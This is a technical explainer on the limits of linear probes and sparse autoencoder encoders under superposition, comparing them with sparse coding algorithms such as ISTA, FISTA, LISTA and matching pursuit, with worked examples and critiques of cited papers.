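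The square comes from guarding against the worst case, in which the cross-talk from all k concepts pushes in the same direction. Each overlap then has to be k times smaller than the tolerance. Overlaps between random directions shrink only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

A better design might conceivably avoid this cost. Garg and colleagues rule out most of the possible savings with a lower bound. For a fixed tolerance, the number of dimensions must be at least of order

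(k²/log k)·log(m/k)

The proof again uses the table of overlaps aᵢ·wⱼ, which has entries close to 1 on its diagonal and rank at most d. In a valid readout, no row can have 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in size. If one did, k of those entries would have the same sign, and a text with exactly those k concepts active would push the probe's error above ε. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, every group of about m/4k concepts must include at least one pair with a large overlap.

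To get from pairs to a whole row, Garg and colleagues treat the concepts as points and draw a line between any two that have a large overlap. Every group of m/4k points contains at least one line. Turán's theorem, a result about such diagrams, then implies that there are enough lines for some concept to have large overlaps with 2k others. That is the forbidden row, so d cannot be as small as assumed. The argument doesn't assume that the probes equal the concept directions, so it holds for any choice of probes.

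The bound still allows a lot of superposition. For a fixed limit k on how many concepts can be active together, the number of linearly readable concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, just as it can for sparse recovery. But doubling k requires about twice as many dimensions for sparse recovery and nearly four times as many for linear readout.

Garg and colleagues show that adding an offset and a ReLU to each probe makes essentially no difference when concepts are either present or absent and the readout only has to detect them. If the ReLU output is positive exactly when the concept is present, a suitable threshold on the underlying linear score separates the same cases. A lower bound of the same form applies if k is below √m. The encoder of a ReLU SAE is a readout of this kind, so it faces the same limit if it must detect every concept in every combination. The result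 doesn't directly cover Top-K encoders, where whether one atom stays active depends on the values of all the others.

### A million concepts, 100 of them active

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a layer that encodes a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. They say that non-linear recovery of the concepts needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. By their figures, a typical hidden size of 4,096 is large enough for non-linear recovery but far too small for linear recovery.

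For sparse recovery, k·log(m/k) is 100 × log(10,000), or 921. For linear readout, (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is 10,000/4.61 × 9.21, or 20,000. But the theorems show only that the requirement is proportional to these expressions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues got these figures by setting both constants of proportionality to 1, without saying so. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 2 as a typical constant for sparse recovery, and in their synthetic experiments recovery began to succeed at about that value.

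| Readout | Formula | Dimensions for m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse recovery, constant 1 | k·log(m/k) | about 920 |
| Sparse recovery, constant 2 | 2k·log(m/k) | about 1,840 |
| Linear, lower-bound formula with constant 1 | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) | about 20,000 |
| Linear, random construction with ε = 0.5 | 4k²·log(m)/ε² | about 2.2 million |

The claim about sparse recovery still holds after the correction, since 1,840 is less than half of 4,096. It would fail only if the constant were above about 4.4.

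The figure for linear readout is much less certain. Garg and colleagues don't work out the constant in their lower bound, which also depends on the tolerance ε. The bound as stated requires ε to be larger than √5·k^1.5/√m, which is 2.24 in this example. That tolerance is meaningless for values between −1 and 1, because a probe that always outputs 0 is never off by more than 1. With 100 active concepts and a tolerance of 0.5, the theorem applies only above 20 million concepts. Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where k is on the order of log m, or about 14 active concepts out of a million. Their version for present-or-absent concepts allows k = 100 as stated, although one step of its proof seems to need about four million concepts.

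In the last row of the table, the random construction guarantees a linear readout at 2.2 million dimensions, but a million would be enough to give each concept its own dimension. The theory establishes how the requirement grows when m is very large, but it doesn't establish a requirement of 20,000 dimensions at these numbers.

### Worst case and typical case

All of these bounds concern the worst possible combination of active concepts. A typical combination is far kinder to a linear probe.

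If a million concepts are stored along random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the overlap (dot product) between two of those directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. When 100 concepts are active at strength 1, a probe along the direction of another, inactive concept gives a score equal to the sum of 100 small overlaps. Some are positive and some negative, so they mostly cancel, and the score has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. If the probed concept is active too, the score is centred on 1 instead of 0.

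A threshold of 0.5 lies 3.2 standard deviations from either centre, so the probe wrongly flags about 0.07% of inactive cases and misses about 0.07% of active ones. On a balanced test set, it would be right more than 99.9% of the time, even though the layer has less than a quarter of the 20,000 dimensions that linear recovery supposedly needs.

In the worst case for the same layer, the 100 active concepts would be the ones whose directions overlap most with the probe. Their overlaps would average about 0.06 and all have the same sign, so the cross-talk would add up to about 6, against a signal of 1. Random sampling would practically never produce that combination, but the definition of linear accessibility requires the probe to work even then.

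The same calculation shows that a linear readout can have a low R² and still classify well. If 100 of a million equally common concepts are active in each text, each concept is present in 1 text out of 10,000, and its variance is about 0.0001. The cross-talk has a variance of 0.024, about 240 times as large. The best linear estimate of the concept's value therefore has an R² of about 0.004, which matches the d/m limit, even though a threshold on the same score classifies almost perfectly.

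Reading the whole code is harder than reading one concept, because small error rates add up. With nearly a million inactive concepts, a false-alarm rate of 0.07% produces about 700 false alarms per activation, alongside the 100 concepts that are present. Only about one in eight of the reported concepts would be correct. A probe for a single concept this rare would also raise about seven false alarms for every genuine detection on natural text. If the concept were present in 5% of texts, nearly 99% of the probe's detections would be genuine.

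Raising the threshold helps when all the active concepts have the same strength. A threshold of 0.74 gives about one false alarm per activation and misses only about five of the 100 active concepts. If strengths vary evenly between 0 and 1, the cross-talk is weaker and a threshold of 0.43 keeps false alarms down to one, but about 43 of the 100 active concepts fall below it. A linear score can't distinguish a weak concept from accumulated cross-talk. Basis pursuit can, because it finds one sparse code that accounts for the whole activation, and if that code included an absent concept, its other entries couldn't make up the rest of the activation.

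A network may never need to recover every concept stored in a layer. As Garg and colleagues point out, the next layer has only as many linear readouts as neurons, far fewer than the number of concepts the previous layer could hold. Each neuron can use the few concepts relevant to its output and tolerate some error in the rest. A single probe trained on a balanced set of examples has a similarly easy task. An SAE's task is harder because it must determine, for every atom on every activation, whether the atom is active and how strongly. On random combinations of concepts, a layer can thus be wide enough for almost any single probe to succeed and still too narrow for a linear readout to recover all the concepts.

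## Why do new combinations of concepts expose the problem?

Training fits a probe only to the combinations of concepts in its data. If every French text in the training set is a legal text, the probe can learn to cancel the cross-talk from the legal concept. But this data doesn't train it to cancel cross-talk that would appear only in French texts on other subjects. Barin-Pacela and colleagues study this in a model with three concepts in two dimensions, which is small enough to solve by hand.

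### A probe that is perfect on the training pairs

Let concept 1 be French, concept 2 legal text and concept 3 dogs. Each text has two active concepts, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. As in the earlier example of compositional shift, the training texts pair legal text with French or with dogs, and the test texts pair French with dogs. The probe's task is to classify texts by whether z₁ is above 1/2, which could mean that a text is mostly in French.

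French has the direction w₁ = (2, 0). The other two directions have length 1 and lie on either side of it, legal text at an angle φ and dogs at an angle θ. Each angle is less than 180°, and their sum is more than 180°. The activations of the three pairs then fill three separate wedges of the plane, so an activation determines which pair produced it and how strong each concept is. Since the activation contains the information the probe needs, any failure comes from the readout.

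Scale the probe vector a so that a·w₁ = 1. On French legal texts, the score is then z₁ + z₂(a·w₂). The correct cut-off is z₁ = 1/2 however strong the legal concept is, so a perfect rule needs a·w₂ = 0 and a threshold of 1/2. In a plane, only one line is perpendicular to w₂, so these two conditions determine the probe completely:

a = (1/2, −cos φ / (2 sin φ))

Its overlap with the dog direction, (cos θ, −sin θ), follows from the angles:

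a·w₃ = −s/2, where s = sin(φ + θ − 180°) / sin φ

Because φ + θ is above 180°, s is positive. On a French text about dogs, the score is z₁ − (s/2)z₃, and the probe answers yes only if

z₁ > 1/2 + (s/2)z₃

The more a text is about dogs, the more French it has to be before the probe detects the French. Every error is a missed positive. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the threshold as safety-relevant, and if the probe were used to detect unsafe text, each error would be an unsafe text classified as safe.

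The same cross-talk is already present in the training data. When both angles are 120°, s is 1, and a legal text about dogs with z₃ = 0.8 gets a score of −0.4, although its true z₁ is 0. That score is still on the correct side of the threshold, so the label is right and the error can't be detected from the training labels. In a French text about dogs, which is a new combination, the same −0.4 reduces a score of 0.6 to 0.2 and changes the answer.

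### How often the probe fails

If we plot the French texts about dogs in a square, with z₃ on the horizontal axis and z₁ on the vertical axis, the correct boundary is a horizontal line at height 1/2. The probe's boundary starts at the same height on the left but rises to 1/2 + s/2 on the right, so the probe misclassifies the texts between the two lines.

If s is at most 1, the errors form a triangle with base 1 and height s/2, so the accuracy is

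1 − s/4

If s is larger, the probe's boundary reaches the top of the square at z₃ = 1/s. The probe is then right about the lower half of the square and about a triangle in the upper left with area 1/(4s), which gives

1/2 + 1/(4s)

| Both angles | s | Accuracy on the new pair | Share of positives missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100° | 0.35 | 91% | 17% |
| 120° | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 150° | 1.73 | 64% | 71% |

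Half of the test texts are positive, so a probe that always answered no would score 50%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that simulations match these two formulas. However, the paper reverses the inequality in its condition for choosing between them. The second formula applies when φ + θ/2 is above 180°, but the paper assigns it to cases below 180°. With both angles at 100°, following the printed condition would give an accuracy of 122%.

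The two angles don't affect accuracy equally. With legal text at 170° and dogs at 100°, accuracy is 54%, but swapping the angles raises it to 75%. When the legal direction is almost opposite to the French one, a probe unaffected by legal text must also be almost perpendicular to the French direction. It picks up very little of the French signal, and scaling that signal back up also magnifies the cross-talk from dogs.

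The lengths of the directions also affect accuracy. Barin-Pacela and colleagues chose a length of 2 for French to simplify the geometry, which also helps the French probe. If all three directions had length 1, its accuracy at 120° would fall from 75% to 62.5%. A probe for dogs would score only 56% on French texts about dogs at 120°, because the interfering French direction is twice as long as the dog direction. A probe for legal text would fail even on the training pairs, since it would have to be perpendicular to both the French and dog directions, which lie along different lines.

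Barin-Pacela and colleagues also describe the failure as a shortcut, in which a classifier tracks legal text instead of French because French always appears with legal text in training. This explanation doesn't fit the three-concept model, because every training example there contains legal text, so its presence carries no information about French, and the perfect probe ignores it. A probe can instead use the fact that texts about dogs are never French in this training set. The shortcut is possible in the paper's larger synthetic datasets, where concept 1 appears in training only with concepts from the first half of the list, while examples without concept 1 draw on the whole list.

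### Reading the whole code instead

A French text about dogs with z₁ = 0.6 and z₃ = 0.8 has an activation of about (0.2, −0.69), again with both angles at 120°. The correct answer is yes, but the linear rule gives a score of 0.2 and outputs no.

A sparse decoder instead looks for a combination of at most two concepts that reproduces the activation. Each pair of directions gives exactly one candidate:

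| Active pair | Code that reproduces the activation |
|---|---|
| French and legal text | (0.2, −0.8, 0) |
| Legal text and dogs | (0, −1.2, −0.4) |
| French and dogs | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

Only the last code has no negative values, so a decoder that requires non-negative strengths recovers the true code exactly and gives the correct answer, yes, even if the pair is new. The linear rule scores 0.2 because it gives the French strength that would be correct if the activation came from a French legal text, although the code for that candidate requires the legal concept to have a strength of −0.8.

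The solution is unique because the values must be non-negative. The restricted isometry property does not hold here, since it would require every combination of up to four concepts to produce a non-zero activation, and French at 1/2 with legal text and dogs at 1 produces exactly zero. Without the non-negativity restriction, even the usual preference for small codes gives the wrong answer. Basis pursuit would return (0.2, −0.8, 0), which misses the French, because the absolute values in that code sum to 1.0, compared with 1.4 for the true code.

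The sparse coding objective printed in the paper allows negative entries, so using it as written with a small penalty would lead to this mistake. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that sparse coding recovers all three concepts on toy data of this kind, so their implementation presumably rules out negative values. In a language model, this restriction is plausible for a concept that is either absent or present to some degree, but less so for one with opposite poles, such as positive and negative sentiment, unless the poles count as separate concepts.

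### Is superposition to blame?

A classifier can also fail on new combinations without any superposition. Suppose the layer has three dimensions and the three directions are perpendicular. The probe must still ignore legal text, but it is now free to give dogs any weight that leaves the training labels correct. Every rule of the form

z₁ − c·z₃ > 1/2

is perfect on the training data as long as c is at least −1/2. French legal texts have z₃ = 0, so c doesn't affect them. Legal texts about dogs have z₁ = 0, and their scores stay at or below the threshold for any c in this range.

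On French texts about dogs, these rules give different answers. With c = 0 the probe is always right. With c = 1/2 it misses half the positives and scores 75%, as in the plane at 120°. With c = −1/2 it also scores 75%, but its errors are false alarms. This is ordinary underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data equally well. Poor accuracy on a new combination is therefore not by itself evidence of superposition.

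Superposition rules out the good options because, in the plane, ignoring legal text requires c to equal s/2. This is nonzero unless the legal and dog directions are exactly opposite, and if they were, the layer could not distinguish legal texts about dogs from texts about neither.

Because of this difference, two remedies can work in three dimensions but not in the plane. The first is to prefer small weights. A classifier that maximises its margin on plentiful training data would choose c = 0, because any weight on dogs makes the weight vector longer without improving the margin. The second is to fit the probe to the value of z₁ instead of the yes-or-no label. This would also force c to zero, since the score on legal texts about dogs would have to be 0. In the plane, the first remedy fails because a probe that ignores legal text has no freedom left, and the second fails because no linear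 function gives the right value of z₁ on both training pairs.

Adding the missing pair, French texts about dogs, to the training set also has different effects in three dimensions and in the plane. In three dimensions, it would push c to zero and the probe would be right on every pair. In the plane, the correct boundary bends, because it must run parallel to the legal direction in one wedge and to the dog direction in another. At 120°, the best straight boundary is perpendicular to the French direction and correctly classifies about 94% of texts in each of the two French pairs.

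So in this example, a linear probe loses 6 percentage points on each pair because a straight line can't follow the bend, and it loses 25 points on the new pair because it was trained without that pair. Most of the loss comes from the gap in the training data, but superposition prevents a linear probe from avoiding the loss.

### More than two dimensions

The plane is an extreme case because cancelling a single concept fixes the probe's direction. In a layer with d dimensions, a probe can be perpendicular to as many as d − 1 other directions, so it can cancel the cross-talk from many familiar partners at once. But each cancellation removes a little of the signal, and scaling the signal back up magnifies the cross-talk from every concept the probe hasn't cancelled.

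For random directions of length 1, a probe that exactly cancels p partners keeps about 1 − p/d of the original squared signal. After rescaling, its overlap with a new concept's direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√(d − p), compared with 1/√d for a probe that cancels nothing. The table extends the earlier calculation for 4,096 dimensions and 100 active concepts, none of which the probe has learned to cancel.

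| Partners cancelled | Typical cross-talk (standard deviation) | Error rate with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 3,000 | 0.30 | about 5% |
| 4,000 | 1.02 | about 31% |

A probe can therefore classify familiar combinations perfectly and new ones poorly, even when the new directions overlap with its target no more than usual. But a classifier in a wide layer rarely has to cancel cross-talk exactly, because small amounts usually don't push its output across the threshold. A regularised probe would probably cancel cross-talk only from the co-occurring concepts that cause errors in training. This may help explain why the dense probe in the jailbreak experiment remained nearly perfect on unfamiliar prompts. The three-concept model shows how a probe can fail on new combinations, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how often real probes fail.

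### When linear structure does help

Research on image networks appears to reach the opposite conclusion. *Beyond Decodability* (ICLR 2025) argues that linear representations allow a network to generalise to new combinations. In a linear representation, as the paper uses the term, the vector for a red square is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square. Decodability only requires that a linear probe can read a property. Networks trained from scratch often had decodable properties that were not represented linearly, and these networks failed on new combinations.

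In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) report the same pattern. They trained image networks to name two properties of a picture, but withheld some combinations of those properties from training. Each property had three values, giving nine combinations. Networks trained on six of them were almost perfect on those six, but their accuracy on new combinations fell by around 78% for handwritten digits and only 3% for the orientation of a shape. When networks trained on only three combinations, accuracy on new ones still dropped by 60–80% with four times as many training images.

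Showing the networks more combinations helped much more:

| Share of combinations in training | Linear probe trained on all combinations | Structure of the features | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Entangled | Around chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | Partly linear | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | 100% | Strongly linear | Above 90% on most datasets |

These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used test accuracy to choose which version of each network to report. Linear structure and generalisation also improved together as the training data became more varied, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other.

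Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, suggest how features can be decodable without having linear structure. With enough features, a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying property, even from an untrained network. In their simulation, a probe on random features recovered two underlying variables almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide, although the features formed a curved surface that the probe flattened. Outside the training range, this probe did worse than one on trained features at small and moderate widths, and caught up only in large networks.

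For networks that do have linear structure, Uselis and colleagues prove that very little training data can be enough. If the vectors add, then

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

and the three familiar pictures determine the vector for the unseen one. With two properties of n values each, two suitably chosen combinations per value are enough to reach every unseen combination in this way and to learn a linear classifier that is right on all of them.

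The three-concept model has perfectly linear structure, yet its linear probe fails. The theorem doesn't apply because it also requires the 2n value vectors to span 2n − 1 dimensions, one fewer than if they were all linearly independent. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can meet this condition for two properties with up to 2,048 values each, but not for a million concepts in superposition. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can break down as the number of values grows.

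The image studies and the three-concept model therefore describe opposite failures. Some image networks failed even though a linear probe trained on examples of every combination could read each property. Their representations were not sums of a separate feature for each property. The three-concept model's representation is exactly such a sum, yet no linear probe is perfect even when trained on examples of every combination.

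*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) argues that a model can generalise to unseen combinations of concepts only if its representations are linear and the parts for different concepts are perpendicular. The argument assumes standard training and three formal requirements on how a model generalises, and it implies limits on how many concepts can be combined in a given number of dimensions. The paper reports partly linear structure with nearly perpendicular parts in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and models with more of this structure did better on unseen combinations.

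Not every kind of readout requires perpendicular directions. The non-negative decoder in the three-concept model works without them, but it was given the directions of all three concepts, whereas an SAE has to learn them from data.

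## How does a single-pass encoder differ from solving each case?

An SAE encoder applies a non-linear rule after its matrix multiplication, so it is not a linear readout. This rule can turn an atom off, but it can't change how the encoder computes the strength of an atom that is on.

### One fixed readout for each atom

The encoder gives each atom i a score, eᵢ·y + bᵢ, where eᵢ is a row of the encoder matrix E and bᵢ is its offset. ReLU, JumpReLU and Top-K all either set that score to zero or leave it unchanged. Whenever an atom is active, its strength is therefore the same linear function of the activation y, regardless of which other atoms are active.

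The correct function for reading an atom's strength depends on which other atoms are active. Suppose French is at (1, 0), legal text at (−0.5, 0.87) and dogs at (−0.5, −0.87). A passage with French at 1 and legal text at 0.4 has the activation (0.8, 0.35). To read the French strength correctly, the encoder needs the vector (1, 0.58), which gives 1 on the French direction and 0 on the legal one, so it returns 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. A passage with French at 1 and dogs at 0.4 has the activation (0.8, −0.35) and needs the vector (1, −0.58). But the encoder has only one row for French, so it applies the same vector to both passages. If that vector is (1, 0.58), it returns 0.6 for the second passage instead of 1, and the compromise (1, 0) returns 0.8 for both.

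A slightly richer function gets every pair right:

z₁ = max(0, y₁ + 0.58y₂, y₁ − 0.58y₂)

When French occurs with legal text, the first score is correct and the second is too low. When it occurs with dogs, the second is correct and the first is too low. When French is absent, neither score is above zero. A network needs one hidden layer to take the larger of two scores, so an SAE encoder can't solve this small problem, but a network one layer deeper can solve it easily.

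Sparse coding handles the general case. If S is the set of active atoms and D_S contains only their columns, the solution with non-negative strengths is

h_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀy − λ)

D_Sᵀy contains the dot products of the activation with the active atoms. The inverse matrix removes the overlap among those atoms, and λ causes the usual shrinkage. Each support has its own matrix, and with 100 active concepts out of a million, there are far too many supports to store a matrix for each. An iterative algorithm doesn't need to store these matrices because it finds the right support for each activation.

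### The theorem and its proof

The amortisation gap is the difference between the code a learned encoder returns and the best code an unrestricted algorithm could find for the same activation. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE encoder always has such a gap under superposition. Their theorem concerns m concepts in d < m dimensions, with up to k ≥ 2 concepts active at once. The concept directions have the restricted isometry property, so sparse recovery is possible in principle, but no encoder made of one matrix multiplication and one ReLU can return the right code for every allowed combination of active concepts.

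Codes with one or two active concepts are enough for the proof. Suppose the encoder is always right. When French is active alone, its score must equal its true strength. Adding legal text doesn't change the strength of French, so it mustn't change the French score. But because the score is linear in the activation, adding legal text changes it by the strength of legal text times the overlap between the French row and the legal direction. That overlap must therefore be zero. The same holds for every pair of concepts, so the table of overlaps between rows and directions has non-zero entries on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. As with perfect linear readouts, such a table is impossible when there are more concepts than dimensions, because its rank would exceed the number of dimensions.

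The argument needs k to be at least 2 because, if only one concept were ever active, the encoder could make all the unwanted overlaps negative and let the ReLU remove them, as in the three-concept plane. When two concepts can be active, a fixed offset can't cancel the cross-talk, which varies with the other concept's strength. The argument also applies to JumpReLU and Top-K, since both leave the scores they keep unchanged.

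### A worst-case claim

The theorem shows that the gap isn't zero, but not how large it is. In the earlier example where each of three concepts is present in 5% of passages, a ReLU encoder returns exactly the right code for all but the 0.7% in which concepts occur together. The theorem applies to this encoder only because of those passages.

The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier, more optimistic results of Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019), which O'Neill and colleagues discuss. Those results assume that an encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and that codes are drawn at random from a suitable distribution. Under these assumptions, the encoder finds the right support with high probability. That guarantee covers most codes rather than all of them, and it allows small errors in the strengths, whereas the theorem requires exact values.

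Sparse coding with a positive λ doesn't recover the strengths exactly either, because the penalty shrinks them. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how often the difficult combinations occur and how large the errors are, and measuring these requires experiments.

### How much do better encoders help on synthetic data?

O'Neill and colleagues generated data with known concepts and directions. In their main experiments, 16 concepts shared eight dimensions and exactly three were active in each example. They compared four ways of finding codes:

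- an SAE encoder;
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds at least one hidden layer to the encoder;
- sparse coding, which learns its own dictionary and optimises each example's code separately;
- an SAE whose encoder they replaced after training with the same kind of optimisation for each example, on the SAE's dictionary.

They scored the codes by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average correlation after matching each learned atom with a different true concept so that the pairs correlate as strongly as possible. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. Applying the same measure to the atoms themselves gives a score for the dictionary.

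| What the methods were given | Result |
|---|---|
| The true codes, as training targets | The widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE |
| The true dictionary | Optimising each code separately scored highest; MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE |
| Neither | Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest on codes; sparse coding and MLPs beat the SAE by about 10% on the dictionary |

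The first row is the cleanest evidence for the gap. Both encoders were trained on the right answers, so neither an imperfect dictionary nor a poor training objective can explain the difference. The gap was slightly wider in a larger experiment with 1,000 concepts, 200 dimensions and 20 active concepts.

The bigger experiment also matches the theory better. With a constant of 2, the sparse-recovery formula gives about 156 dimensions for 20 active concepts out of 1,000, and the bigger experiment had 200. For three active concepts out of 16, the formula gives about ten dimensions, but the main experiments had eight. Some of the errors in the main experiments may therefore come from activations that even a good algorithm would decode incorrectly.

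When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the advantage of a deeper encoder was less consistent. Across many combinations of concepts and dimensions, MLPs did about as well as SAEs, while sparse coding beat SAEs in nearly all cases. Sparse coding's lead shrank when some concepts were much more common than others, which is probably closer to real language. In this setting, replacing the SAE's encoder with per-example optimisation barely improved the codes, an early sign that the dictionary matters too.

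The paper's claims about compute are harder to accept because its formula for sparse coding counts the main matrix multiplication once for the whole dataset instead of once per example. By that formula, sparse coding of 1,024 examples would take about a thirtieth as much compute as passing them through the SAE encoder, although each optimisation step needs multiplications of the same kind. The experiments also measure the gap only on test examples from the same distribution as the training examples.

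### ISTA and FISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) is the simplest standard way of solving the sparse coding problem. It starts with a code of zeros and repeats one update:

h ← S(h − η·Dᵀ(Dh − y))

Dh − y is the reconstruction error. Multiplying it by Dᵀ shows how each coefficient should change to reduce the error, and the step size η controls the size of the change. η should be at most one divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, because larger steps may overshoot. The soft threshold S moves every coefficient towards zero by ηλ and sets any that would cross zero to zero. If coefficients can't be negative, S subtracts ηλ from each one and replaces negative results with zero.

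On the first step h is zero, so the update reduces to S(ηDᵀy), which is a matrix multiplication, a constant offset and a ReLU. An SAE encoder has the same form, so it can be seen as a single ISTA step with learned weights.

The later steps contribute what the encoder lacks. The update can be rearranged as

h ← S((I − ηDᵀD)h + ηDᵀy)

The off-diagonal entries of I − ηDᵀD are the overlaps between atoms, multiplied by −η. An active atom therefore lowers the coefficient of every atom that overlaps positively with it, in proportion to its own strength.

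Suppose French and legal text have atoms of length 1 with a dot product of 0.5, and a passage contains French at strength 1 and no legal text. With λ = 0.1 and the largest allowed step, the first update gives 0.60 for French and 0.27 for legal text. The legal coefficient is positive only because the atoms overlap. The next three updates reduce it to 0.16, 0.08 and 0.03, and the fifth sets it to zero. The French coefficient settles at 0.9. ISTA can also reactivate an atom it has set to zero if the other coefficients later change.

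FISTA, the fast version of ISTA, adds momentum. Before each update it moves the code a little further in the direction of its last change:

q = h⁽ᵗ⁾ + β(h⁽ᵗ⁾ − h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

It then applies the ISTA update to q instead of h. A fixed schedule sets β to 0 on the first step, 0.28 on the second and 0.43 on the third, and β eventually gets close to 1. This guarantees that after t steps the objective is within a constant multiple of 1/t² of its best value, compared with 1/t for ISTA.

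This guarantee holds because the problem is convex when the dictionary is fixed, so it has no inferior local minima. Klindt and colleagues' description of sparse inference as non-convex and NP-hard applies to the related problem of limiting the number of active atoms directly, which the L1 penalty replaces with a tractable one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues confirmed that the starting point did not matter in practice, finding that FISTA scored the same after 100 iterations whether it started from zeros or from an SAE's code.

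### LISTA

ISTA can take hundreds of steps. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed learned ISTA (LISTA), which fixes the number of steps in advance and treats each as a layer of a neural network:

h ← S(Wₜh + Bₜy)

In ISTA, the two matrices are computed from the dictionary and stay the same at every step. LISTA instead learns both matrices and the thresholds in S separately for each layer t. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the result as a network trained to emulate the sparse encoding process. Researchers call the general technique of turning an algorithm's steps into layers "unrolling".

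According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, LISTA matches the quality of FISTA's solutions in 10–20 layers. The theorem's rank argument also doesn't apply to LISTA, because each layer after the first can correct the previous estimate. But LISTA is still amortised. Its matrices are fitted to training examples, so FISTA's guarantee for any activation doesn't automatically carry over.

### Matching pursuit

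Matching pursuit builds the code one atom at a time. It computes the dot product of every atom with the activation, selects the atom with the largest dot product, and uses that value as the atom's coefficient. It then subtracts the atom's contribution from the activation, leaving a residual, and repeats the procedure on the residual until it has selected a set number of atoms.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) turned this procedure into an SAE encoder called MP-SAE. Training improves the dictionary by passing gradients back through the successive selections. The encoder has no separate weight matrix because it uses the dictionary atoms themselves to make each selection.

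Working on the residual solves part of the overlap problem. Once the algorithm has selected and subtracted French, a legal atom that scored well only because it overlapped with French no longer scores well. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared MP-SAE with four single-pass designs on images of handwritten digits. With ten active atoms per image, MP-SAE kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. MP-SAE's dictionary contained more overlapping atoms, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped little. Early selections tended to capture coarse structure and later ones finer details.

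The method's weakness is that it never revises an earlier step. A wrongly selected atom stays in the code and distorts every later residual, and even a correctly selected atom can keep the wrong coefficient.

### Two overlapping atoms

Suppose a passage contains French at strength 1 and legal text at strength 0.8, whose atoms have a dot product of 0.5.

The activation's dot product with the French atom is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, and with the legal atom it is 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3. Both are too high because each includes half of the other concept's strength.

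Matching pursuit selects French first and gives it a coefficient of 1.4. Subtracting 1.4 times the French atom lowers the legal atom's dot product by 0.7, from 1.3 to 0.6. The French coefficient therefore includes part of the legal concept's contribution, and the legal coefficient ends up too small.

The penalised problem adjusts both coefficients together. With λ = 0.1, the solution satisfies two equations:

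h₁ + 0.5h₂ = 1.4 − 0.1

0.5h₁ + h₂ = 1.3 − 0.1

They give h₁ = 0.93 and h₂ = 0.73.

| Method | French (true value 1) | Legal text (true value 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products with the atoms | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Penalised joint solution, λ = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The joint solution is the closest of the three, but it isn't exact. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the general form of this example to argue that FISTA converges to the correct coefficients, but this is true only in the limit as λ approaches zero. For two active atoms with a dot product of ρ, both coefficients are too low by λ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.067 here, and a concept weaker than that would disappear from the code. A smaller λ reduces the shrinkage but lets more spurious atoms into the code when the activation is noisy.

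Refitting removes the shrinkage without changing λ. Once an algorithm has chosen the active atoms, it can solve for their coefficients again without the penalty, which gives exactly 1 and 0.8 in this example. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits after every selection, so it also corrects the inflated French coefficient. It still can't drop an atom it selected by mistake.

A well-trained SAE encoder would also get this example right, because with only two atoms, each row of the encoder can be perpendicular to the other atom. The example shows how the algorithms treat overlap, but overlap can cause errors in a single-pass encoder only when there are more atoms than dimensions.

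### Guarantees, training and cost

| Method | Work for each activation | Learned parts besides the dictionary | Guarantee for a given dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | One pass | Encoder weights and offsets | None for every code; likely recovery under assumptions |
| FISTA | 100–300 iterations | None | Reaches the minimum of the penalised problem |
| LISTA | 10–20 layers | Two matrices and a set of thresholds per layer | Fast convergence in some theoretical settings |
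| Matching pursuit | One step per active atom | None | None that it finds the best sparse code |

Standard deep-learning tools can train SAEs, LISTA and MP-SAE end to end, adjusting the dictionary and any other parameters together. FISTA has no parameters of its own to train. To learn a dictionary with it, a researcher alternates between running FISTA on a batch of activations and updating the dictionary to reconstruct them better, which is slower than training end to end. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest a compromise: learn the dictionary with an SAE or LISTA and use FISTA only to compute the final codes.

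Iteration counts alone can understate how much computation or how many parameters a method needs. One FISTA iteration multiplies by the dictionary and then by its transpose, which is about twice the work of an SAE encoder pass, so 100–300 iterations take roughly as much computation as 200–600 encoder passes. LISTA needs fewer steps, but in its original form each layer has a matrix with one row and one column per atom. For a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, that is about 268 million learned parameters per layer, or 2.7 billion for ten layers, roughly as many as in Gemma 2 2B.

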